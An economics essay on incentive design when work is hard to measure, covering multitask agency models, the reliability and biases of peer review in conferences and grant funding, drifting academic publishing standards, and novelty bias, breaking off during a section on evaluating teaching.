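Homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to what each buyer can check. Commercial building is more standardised, so a company can specify the quality it wants and monitor it. A homeowner can tell whether the work is late, but she can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

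Their proof that the homeowner should pay a fixed price assumes that the builder's cost depends only on his total hours. It also assumes that he is content to work a certain number of hours without an incentive, and that the job is worthless if he gives no attention to the unmeasured qualities. On a fixed price, he doesn't mind how he splits those hours, so he is willing to split them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed always earns him more than an hour spent on care, so he spends every hour on speed. If she fines him for speed, he gives it no attention. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

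Setting c = 1 in the worked example makes the cost of effort ½(t₁ + t₂)². On a fixed wage, the performer supplies 6 units of effort in total. If the employer asks for an even split, she gets 3 units on each task, worth 12 at the original values. With a bonus of only 0.1, she gets 6.1 units on the first task and none on the second, worth 6.1.

That jump makes the result look stronger than it is. Few people are so indifferent between two tasks that a trivial bonus would determine how they divide all their effort. With c = 0.5, the same bonus of 0.1 moves the efforts only from (4, 4) to about (4.13, 3.93). When tasks compete closely and the unmeasured one matters, an employer can reasonably conclude that the bonus should be small, but not that it must be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the clause may be missing because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would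 void a deadline.

The paper applies the same reasoning to workers who use someone else's property. A machine operator on piece rates can raise his output by skipping maintenance, and the damage may not show for years. If he owned the machine, he would bear the loss, so a strong reward for output would be safer. When the paper was written, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise much alike.

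A study of electronics companies by Anderson and Schmittlein also fits the model. It found that the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Neither this study nor the restaurant evidence tests the model directly. Restaurants were not assigned to franchisees at random, and the sales study explains only who employs the staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom infer from this how the staff's pay should differ.

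Since the employer can't reward the unmeasured task, she can use pay to encourage it only by reducing the bonus on the measured one. She also has tools other than pay, such as giving the two tasks to different people or limiting the worker's outside work.

### Noise and distortion

In the teacher's case, the test could do harm even if it were perfectly accurate. Baker (1992) showed more generally, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, that a reward based on something other than the employer's real objective will usually fail to produce the best effort, even from a performer who doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, then separated two properties of performance measures. A measure is *noisy* if chance affects it, and *distorted* if different kinds of effort don't raise it in the same proportions as they raise the value of the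 work.

A village bakery's takings on one day are a noisy measure of how well the baker works, because rain keeps customers at home. Over a year, the wet and dry days largely even out. As an example of distortion, *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) retells Prendergast's report that AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines in their programs, which turned out longer than necessary. A line count contains almost no error, but the engineers would have had the same reason to write too many lines even if the company had counted every line they ever wrote.

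Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give Baker's distinction in a compact form. Let f list how much a unit of each effort adds to the value of the work, and let g list how much it adds to the measure. Suppose that effort costs ½(t₁² + … + tₙ²), so the tasks don't compete, and that the performer does nothing without a bonus. The best bonus on the measure is then

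a = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries, |g|² is the sum of the squares of the entries of g, and σ² is the variance of the error. Noise appears only in σ². Distortion is the angle θ between f and g, defined by cos θ = f·g/(|f||g|). If the measure rises in exact proportion to value, the angle is zero.

Suppose two tasks are worth 3 and 4 per unit of effort, so f = (3, 4). An employer who could dictate the efforts would ask for 3 and 4 units. The work would be worth 25 and the effort would cost 12.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5. An aligned measure, g = (3, 4), counts both tasks at their true worth but has a large error (rσ² = 25). A distorted measure, g = (1, 0), counts only the first task, and its error is just as large relative to its scale (rσ² = 1). The employer can take one reading or average 25 readings with independent errors, which divides σ²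 by 25. The table gives the surplus under the best bonus in each case.

| | One reading | Average of 25 readings | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned measure | 6.25 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Distorted measure | 2.25 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

More data brings the aligned measure close to the ideal surplus of 12.5. The distorted measure cannot exceed 4.5, because even exact readings leave out the second task. In this model, a noiseless measure can deliver a share of the ideal surplus equal to cos²θ. Here cos θ = 0.6, so the share is 36 per cent. More data cannot remove this limit, just as a larger panel cannot remove a bias that all its judges share. More data can even do harm if it leads an employer to believe that an accurate count justifies a bigger bonus than the formula allows.

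Distortion can also come from activities that raise the measure but add no value, a case Thiele considers. The employer then rewards the useless activity and also has to pay the worker enough to make up for the trouble of doing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1989 case in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.

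Adding a different measure can help where more readings of the same one cannot. Thiele cites his earlier result that enough suitable measures, properly combined, can remove the distortion altogether. Suppose the employer in the last example finds a second measure that counts both tasks equally, g = (1, 1). If she pays 4 per unit on the new measure and subtracts 1 per unit on the old one, the performer earns 3 for each unit of the first task and 4 for each unit of the second, which is what they are worth. She has to subtract because the new measure counts the first task too heavily. But if none of the available measures reflects the second task, as is often the case for hard-to-judge tasks, no combination of them can reward it.

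Baker's account explains why a school system may test all its pupils without tying teachers' pay to the scores. The scores can be informative as long as nobody's income depends on them, but tying pay to them would give teachers a reason to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen object that teachers may have that reason even without a bonus. High scores can lead the school's administrators to think a teacher is talented, which may bring her a raise or a better class later. Removing a bonus leaves these career incentives in place, and they don't always favour useful work. If a teacher can impress the administrators with something of little value, the best bonus on an imperfect measure may be larger in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, because it draws her effort away from impressing them.

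## What happens when rewards follow a judge's opinion

When an employer can't measure the most important part of a job, they can base pay on the opinion of someone who understands the work. Economists call this *subjective evaluation*. A head teacher who sits in on lessons can credit a teacher for encouraging curiosity, which tests don't measure, and refuse credit to one who raised his pupils' scores by giving them the answers. But her opinion depends partly on which lessons she saw. She may also share a prejudice with most other heads, such as a liking for quiet classrooms, and the teachers know that she is the person they have to impress.

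### Disagreement between judges

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works, rather than between judges or days. If a score S is again quality Q plus an independent error E, reliability is p = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). It is also the correlation between two judges' scores for the same works, so researchers can estimate it without knowing the works' true quality.

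When p is low, the highest-scored work is on average much worse than its score. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a work with score S is μ + p(S − μ), where μ is the average score. With p = 0.3 and an average of 5, a paper that scores 8 has an expected quality of only 5.9. A few such papers deserve their 8, but more of them are slightly good papers that had a generous reader, because slightly good papers are much more common than excellent ones. For the same reason, the lowest-scored work is on average better than its score. A prize for the top score therefore partly rewards luck, and the winner's next piece of work will probably score lower.

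Since averaging k independent scores divides Var(E) by k, the mean has a reliability of

k·p / (1 + (k − 1)·p).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With p = 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.56, and it takes about ten to reach 0.8. Another ten would add less than 0.1. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, which is not the case if they have talked to each other first.

### Two committees for the same papers

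An organisation can find out how far its decisions depend on who makes them by having two groups judge the same cases separately, but few want to do the extra work. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has done it twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review the same tenth of the submissions. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

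*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021. This time the organisers didn't tell the reviewers that a second committee had the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected if committees had accepted the same share at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
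| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different set of reviewers. The 23.0 per cent disagreement rate for 2021 is slightly low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6 per cent. But many split decisions concerned borderline papers. The organisers had asked the people recommending decisions to note which ones could go either way, and if these count as agreements, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent. Some of the remaining disagreements were striking, including 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

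The committees disagreed most about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers to highlight at the conference, and only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how many people a paper will interest, which may be more subjective than its quality. Even without that subjectivity, a stricter threshold would make acceptance more arbitrary, because chance errors in a paper's favor contribute more to rankings near the top.

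The correlation between the committees also gives an estimate of p, the reliability of one review. In 2014 each committee had at least three reviewers per paper. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for three reviewers and a correlation of 0.55 gives a p of about 0.29. Cortes and Lawrence get a higher figure by splitting each score into the paper's quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). Once they remove leniency, quality accounts for half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores. They consider this consistent with the observed correlation of 0.55, but that correlation is between averages, and if p were 0.5, the averages of three reviews should correlate at 0.75.

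Reviewers who influence each other could explain the gap. If they adjust their scores after reading each other's comments, a statistical model may wrongly count their agreement as a shared perception of quality. Huang (2026) warns of this error in *The Review Lottery*, a newer study of ICLR, a similar conference that publishes its reviews. Huang used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, which disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. The method gave 21.9 per cent disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with four reviewers per paper, while the actual figure was 26.6 per cent. The study is an exploratory preprint by one independent researcher and is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it suggests that the problem has not gone away.

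*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simpler comparison, covering 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer had scored a paper above another paper, a different reviewer agreed 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If scores are roughly normally distributed, 61 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.34, close to the 0.29 from NeurIPS in 2014.

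So p = 0.3 is realistic, and ten reviews per paper would make decisions much more consistent. But NeurIPS had a little over 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021, so each unpaid reviewer would have had to write about eleven reviews.

### Grant proposals

Judging a proposal should be harder than judging a finished paper, because the research hasn't happened yet. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, reviewers score proposals separately before meeting in panels. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals, and found that reviewers did not agree on the quality of the same proposal. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but the reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses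 into a score.

Discussing grant proposals brought reviewers into agreement with their own panel but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels. Agreement within a panel could therefore have misled its members into thinking that experts largely agree about which proposals are good.

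A serious objection to the finding of no agreement is that all the proposals in the study had eventually won funding, some only after revision. If proposals are almost equally good, Var(Q) is small, and reliability will be near zero however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, tested this with 72 applications to another biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, a single review had a reliability of 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. For the top-scoring applications alone, the estimates were low and sometimes zero.

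This shows that grant reviewers have some ability to tell good proposals from bad. That ability is less useful to a funder that can support only one proposal in ten and so has to choose among the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compared pairs of reviewers on whether an application was good enough to fund. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

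Estimates of how many reviewers a funder would need depend heavily on the range of proposals. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. The average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviews. All the proposals had eventually won funding, although half were reviewed in their original, rejected version.

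A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), avoids that restriction. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the averages the funders used reached 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The specialists may notice more things that informed people can reasonably dispute, or they may receive the most complicated applications.

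Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all differences in how strict reviewers are would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement arises because a particular reviewer reacts to a particular application in a way that colleagues don't.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for a large European fellowship programme agreed closely even before they met. Reviewers' scores also predict later results somewhat. *Does peer review choose the best science?* found that, among proposals the NIH had funded, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that productivity varied widely at any given score. The two results are compatible because a modest average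 difference across thousands of grants is little help in predicting which of two good proposals will do better.

The 2014 NeurIPS papers followed a similar pattern. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no relationship between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores received fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and comparing accepted papers with each other narrows the range of quality, but the agreement data from grant review fit the same conclusion.

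### Biases that judges share

Judges whose ratings are highly reliable can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but make bad choices. Something like this may happen in grant review. Of the criteria Forscher and colleagues examined, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because they all counted publications and earlier grants.

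A shared bias distorts the ranking when it favours some works over others. Let a score be S = Q + B + E, where Q is quality, B is a bonus that all judges give for something irrelevant, such as a famous name, and E is the individual judge's error. Suppose Q, B and E are independent, with variances of 2, 1 and 7. Judges agree about Q + B, so a single score has a reliability of (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, the same as before. Averaging scores across judges removes E but not B.

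| Judges averaged | Reliability | Share of variation due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

With a hundred judges, the scores are almost perfectly repeatable, but a third of their variation still comes from fame. A duplicate-committee experiment can't detect this bias, because both committees share it. To detect it, researchers have to vary what the judges know. In 2017 the organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, showed authors' names to some reviewers of each paper and hid them from others. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable to famous authors and prestigious institutions.

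Hiding names removes only one source of bias. Reviewers may also prefer familiar methods, which they can still recognize in anonymous papers, and that shared preference can affect which topics researchers choose to study. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time. If mistakes vary, an unusual paper has some chance of reaching a sympathetic reviewer.

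### Work made to please the judge

Performers can make a judge's opinion less informative by trying to match it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models an employee who has to find something out for a manager. The manager can't check his answer against the truth, so she compares it with her own rough estimate and pays him more the closer the two are.

Suppose the manager privately thinks a warehouse will cost £10 million to build, and an analyst's research points to £14 million. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess at her estimate is his own estimate, so he reports £14 million and the scheme works as she intended. If he has heard her mention £10 million, he earns most by reporting £10 million. If he has only a vague hint of her estimate, he reports a figure in between. She may take his report as independent confirmation when it partly repeats her own opinion.

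The manager wants the truth, but even an analyst with no inclination to flatter has reason to conform, because she pays him for matching her own estimate. A bigger reward gives him more reason to research the cost carefully, but also more reason to shade his answer toward hers. Prendergast concludes that employers may do better without incentive pay, because they then get honest reports. The model also suggests that a manager should keep her opinion to herself until she has the report, although this is difficult with someone who has worked for her for years. Developers who train AI systems on human approval face a similar problem.

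Employees also spend time trying to influence the judge that they could have spent on the work. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, calls attempts to sway a manager's decisions *influence activities*. They include lobbying for a promotion, building a case for a better assignment and making sure the manager hears about every success. These activities waste time even when they are honest, and employees have a reason to engage in them whenever a manager has discretion over something they care about.

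An organisation may therefore gain by limiting its managers' discretion. If ten people each spend 20 hours competing for a promotion, the company loses 200 hours of work. Promoting whoever has served longest would save those hours but might put a worse candidate in the job, so the rule is worthwhile only if choosing the better candidate would benefit the company by less than 200 hours of work. Many airlines let cabin crew choose routes in order of seniority, so crew have little reason to charm the person who draws up the schedule. Paying similar wages for different jobs also reduces lobbying, because employees gain less by getting one job rather than another.

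### Why opinion-based pay depends on trust

A salesman can sue his employer over an unpaid commission because a court can count his sales. If the employer promised him a bonus for good judgment instead, she can say that his judgment was poor and keep the money, and a court could not easily prove her wrong.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, explain why she might still pay. If she cheats, employees stop believing her promises, and from then on she can reward only what she can count. Let V be her yearly profit while employees trust her, V₀ her yearly profit after they stop, and i the yearly interest rate. She gains the bonus b once by breaking her promise and loses V − V₀ every year afterwards, so the promise is believable only if

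b ≤ (V − V₀) / i.

If trust is worth £5,000 a year to her and the interest rate is 10 per cent, she can credibly promise up to £50,000. A company that may close next year can promise much less, because it has little future profit to lose.

The formula implies that a better count can make subjective evaluation impossible. Suppose the employer finds a more accurate measure, which raises V₀ until trust adds only £1,000 a year. The largest believable bonus falls to £10,000, and if the work needs a bigger one, employees won't believe her promise. But Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also show that a count and an opinion can support a profitable scheme together when neither would alone. The count provides part of the incentive, so she can promise a smaller, more believable bonus for the rest.

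The model assumes that employees can tell when their employer has cheated them. On a hard-to-judge task, an honest employer may disagree with her employees about whether the work was good. Employees who receive no bonus may then lose trust in her even though she kept her word.

### When expert judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters, whose quick decisions were often very good. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation has to contain cues that are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert has to have learned those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can be just as confident when neither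 condition holds.

An anaesthetist has far more chances than a radiologist to find out when she was wrong, even if both have decades of experience. If she gives too much of a drug, she sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, whereas a radiologist who misses a small tumour may never hear about it.

Feedback can also mislead judges who influence the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably giving them the disease. A funder can similarly help cause the success she predicts. If she gives money, equipment and a good reputation to a researcher she considers promising, the researcher is more likely to succeed whether or not the funder's judgment was right.

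Kahneman and Klein add that people can be expert in some parts of their job and not in others. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of statistical errors, and has often had others confirm them, has good reason to trust her sense that an analysis is wrong. She has had far fewer chances to test her sense that a proposal will open up a new field, because few proposals do and it may take twenty years to find out.

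## What academic work rewards and neglects

A referee who can't tell whether a paper's main idea will matter in twenty years can still ask for another robustness check. Universities hire and promote researchers largely on their publications, so requests like this affect how researchers spend their time. The economists Glenn Ellison and George Akerlof have proposed explanations for how a whole field can come to overvalue what referees can easily assess.

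### Ideas and polish

Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, distinguishes two kinds of quality in papers. One, q, is the importance of the main ideas. The other, r, covers what authors usually improve when they revise, such as robustness checks, extensions, exposition and the discussion of related work. An earlier version, Ellison (2000), calls r "craftsmanship and polish". Improving r is valuable, since a robustness check may reveal that the main result is wrong.

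In the model, referees consider a paper worth publishing if

αq + (1 − α)r ≥ z,

where α is the weight on ideas and z is the threshold. Each author has a fixed amount of time and first spends part of it on the idea. A referee then sees q and tells the author how much r the paper needs, which is (z − αq)/(1 − α). The author spends some or all of the remaining time on revisions, and the editor accepts the best papers until the journal is full.

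In one of Ellison's examples, ideas and polish count equally and the journal accepts 30 per cent of papers. Authors spend about 83 per cent of their time on the idea, and its quality, q, falls between 0 and 0.83. Authors with a q below 0.48 give up, because no revision could get the paper accepted. Those with a q above 0.68 revise just enough to be sure of acceptance. Those in between spend all their remaining time on revisions and may still be rejected, so the papers that narrowly miss acceptance have fairly weak ideas and a lot of polish.

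The model does not determine α, the weight given to ideas. If everyone expects a weight of 0.8, referees apply it and authors adapt to it, so it persists, as would a weight of 0.3.

Nobody announces α and z, so referees have to infer them from the referee reports on their own papers and from the editor's decisions on papers they refereed. Suppose they all set the threshold slightly too high. Too few papers meet it, so the editor fills the remaining space with papers that the referees thought fell short. These papers tend to have weaker ideas and heavy polish, because their authors revised as much as they could. Referees correctly lower their estimate of the threshold, but they also wrongly conclude that polish counts for more than they thought.

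For example, suppose referees believe that q and r count equally and must add up to 1.1, so that α = 0.5 and z = 0.55. A paper with q = 0.8 then needs r = 0.3, and the referees ask its author for that. Next, the editor accepts a paper with q = 0.5 and r = 0.52, a total of only 1.02. Both papers would be on the borderline if α ≈ 0.42 and z ≈ 0.51. Ellison's referees fit all their evidence at once and change their beliefs gradually, so they would move only part of the way towards these values.

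The drift would soon end if referees learned the right threshold, but in the model they never do, because authors slightly overestimate the r of their first drafts. An author who has met a referee's demands therefore thinks the standard was higher than it was, and she applies that higher standard when she referees other papers. The threshold stays slightly too high, there are more surprise acceptances, and α falls again. When authors overestimate r by 0.01, α takes about 200 rounds to fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

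The drift stops before ideas lose all their weight. Once no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance, every author with a chance revises as much as possible, so heavy polish no longer distinguishes the surprise acceptances. In Ellison's example, the drift stops when α, the weight on ideas, is about 0.34.

The trend Ellison wanted to explain is large. Between 1975 and 1999, the average article in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, grew from about 15 pages to 31, and the time between first submission and final resubmission rose from about 9 months to 26. Most fields had some growth, but it was smaller in the sciences. These figures suggest that r rose, but they don't show that q fell, because nobody measured q.

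Ellison mentions other possible causes, including more competition for journal space and technology that makes revisions easier. The drift could also happen without vanity, because referees who pad their lists of demands to impress editors would have the same effect. He also accepts the criticism that his result is fragile, since slight overconfidence would hardly matter if something else, such as readers' tastes, moved the field towards a particular α.

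### Hard and soft questions

Akerlof (2020) claims in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics rewards "hard" research, which is precise and usually relies on a formal model or statistics. Economics therefore ignores important questions that are difficult to study with such methods, he argues. Soft research might instead use interviews, history or a verbal argument. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission*, Akerlof (2017) treats this as a multitask problem: if economists recognise only simple models and statistical analysis as scientific, they turn to problems that are easy to pursue that way.

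Akerlof gives three causes. The first is that economists are proud of being more rigorous than other social scientists. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics is the most scientific of the social sciences. The second is that departments judge people by their papers, and a technically difficult paper is evidence of ability even if its subject is trivial.

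The third cause is that economics attracts people who enjoy technical problems. They later referee papers and sit on hiring committees, which strengthens the preference for such problems. Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modelled a similar process in "Beetles" (2017). If tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs, a field may never abandon a false theory, especially when the evidence against it is weak.

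Akerlof gives motivation as one example of a neglected topic. Economists usually assume that people maximise profit or utility, but he thinks people often act on stories they tell themselves. He also points to the 2008 financial crisis, which few economists foresaw, although specialists had separately studied house prices, mortgage securities and bank runs.

His own paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", about used cars whose sellers know more than the buyers, uses only simple mathematics. Two journals rejected it as trivial, and a third rejected it because the referees thought it was wrong. It came out in 1970 and helped him win a Nobel prize in 2001. This shows that referees can badly misjudge an important paper, but many of the papers they reject as trivial are trivial.

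It is less obvious why editors would prefer a hard paper on a minor question to a soft paper on a major one, since a journal's reputation depends on important papers. One possible reason is that readers soon forget a dull but correct article but may remember an embarrassing mistake for years. Suppose a soft paper has a one in five chance of becoming a classic and will otherwise turn out to be wrong. Publishing it may be a good bet for the field, but four times out of five it will make the editor look foolish. Editors are also professors, who are used to grading essays for what they reveal about the student, so they may reward difficulty because it shows intelligence and effort.

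A better defence of rigour is that other people can check it. A formal model forces its author to state the assumptions, and a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the faulty step. Referees can usually settle whether a proof is valid, but they may never agree on whether the theorem is important. A field that stopped requiring rigour might publish more important work but would also publish more mistakes.

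This is a good argument for precision, but it doesn't justify difficulty. A proof that takes two pages of algebra is just as rigorous as an earlier proof of the same result that took twenty pages of advanced mathematics, and it is easier to check. An editor who looks for signs of effort may still think less of the shorter proof.

Akerlof's claim is hard to test because nobody can count the papers that economists didn't write. "What's Worth Knowing?", a survey by Peter Andre and Armin Falk, gives some indirect support. Most of the nearly 10,000 economists surveyed were dissatisfied with the topics and aims of research in their field. On average they wanted research to be more relevant to policy, more multidisciplinary and more disruptive. In Ellison's model, each referee applies the standard she thinks the others apply, which suggests how a norm could survive even if most of a field disliked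 it. But the economists surveyed also disagreed widely about which research is worth doing, so a journal that selected papers for importance would have trouble deciding which papers were important.

### Novel research

Referees who reward what they can check may undervalue unusual work, because they have less to compare it with. *Academic Publishing New Rules New Opportunities*, a Social Science Research Council essay, reports its authors' impression that reviewers prefer a safe, uninteresting paper to a bold one. Others have tried to measure this preference.

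In "Bias against novelty in science" (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 across all scientific fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. About 11 per cent of papers made at least one new combination. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1 per cent by citations in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which are averages of recent citations per article. A university that judges researchers by early citations or by the journals they publish in will therefore tend to undervalue such papers.

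An unusual reference list is a rough proxy for novelty. A routine paper that applies a statistical method from another field may count as novel, while a new theory that cites familiar journals does not.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment on grant proposals, published in 2016 as "Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier". They asked 142 researchers at a medical school to each review 15 proposals, chosen at random from a larger pool. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, and so did proposals close to the reviewer's own expertise. The second result is more convincing because the random assignment let the team compare close and distant reviewers of the same proposal. The result about novelty compares different proposals, and the novel ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. The low scores for novel proposals might also have been right, since a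 very new idea is often less likely to work.

A later study of journals found the opposite. In "Is novel research worth doing?" (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. Journals accepted the fifth of manuscripts with the most unusual combinations of references at a rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least unusual fifth. They also favoured manuscripts that otherwise drew on conventional combinations.

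These results may be compatible. A journal referee can see whether a novel experiment worked, but a grant reviewer has to guess whether one will. Also, authors who expect referees to dislike an unusual paper may never send it to *Cell*. There is decent evidence that short-term citation counts undervalue novel work, but the evidence that reviewers dislike it is mixed.

### Paying for publications

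In the early 1990s Australia began to base some university funding on the number of publications each university produced, with little regard for their quality. Linda Butler studied the results in "Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications" (2003). Australia's share of the articles in a major international index rose by about 25 per cent in a decade, while its rank for citation impact among 11 comparable countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler concluded that universities had responded to the formula by publishing more papers of lower impact.

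This became a standard example of the harm that counting publications can do. But the fall began in 1988, so the formula can't explain all of it. Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer data series in "Perverse effects of output-based research funding?" (2017). They found that Australia's output and citation impact had both increased after the reform, and concluded that any effect on quality was positive. Butler and several other researchers published replies disputing the paper's method and its account of how Australian funding worked.

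Both sides compare one country before and after a change, but universities were also growing at the time and other countries were reforming their own systems. The rise in output fits what the multitask model predicts for a measured activity. It is much less certain that quality fell, and Australia is a weaker example than its frequent use suggests.

### Races to publish first

Quality can suffer even when it is easy to measure. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes standard quality measures for each structure. Resolution measures how fine the detail in the data is, and R-free measures how well the proposed structure predicts data that the researchers set aside before fitting it.

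Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these measures in "Race to the Bottom" to study competition between teams. Scientists get credit for being first, so a team that keeps improving a structure risks a rival publishing before it does. To simplify their model, suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of publishing in any given month and the loser gets nothing. A team should then publish as soon as another month of work would raise the value of its paper by less than 5 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, the team would work on the structure for longer. Important proteins attract more rivals, so the model predicts that teams will rush the structures that matter most.

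Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew before the work began. Proteins with more potential attracted more competition, and teams finished work on them faster and at lower quality. These proteins may also be harder to work on, so they looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists have less to gain from being first. The link between potential and low quality was weaker there. This makes it more credible that competition lowers quality, although these groups may also choose different proteins.

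In another paper, "Scooped!", Hill and Stein estimated how much a team loses when a rival publishes first. The scooped team's paper was 18 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20 per cent fewer citations. If being scooped removes a fifth of a paper's value rather than all of it, the monthly threshold in the example falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the structural biologists they surveyed expected a bigger loss than the data showed, so they would feel more pressure to hurry than the actual loss justifies.

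### Teaching

In *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, Thiele (2007) recalls Kerr's observation that many professors neglect their teaching because it is harder to assess than research and promotion depends mainly on research. Thiele also cites James Brickley and Jerold Zimmerman's study of a business school at the University of Rochester that began to reward teaching more heavily in the early 1990s. Student ratings soon rose, and research output fell.

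Higher ratings are an improvement only if they reflect better teaching. Scott Carrell and James West tested whether they do in "Does Professor Quality Matter?" (2010), using data on about 10,500 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, and everyone who takes a course sits the same exams. Students must also take follow-on courses in related subjects, so the researchers could see how a professor's former students did later.

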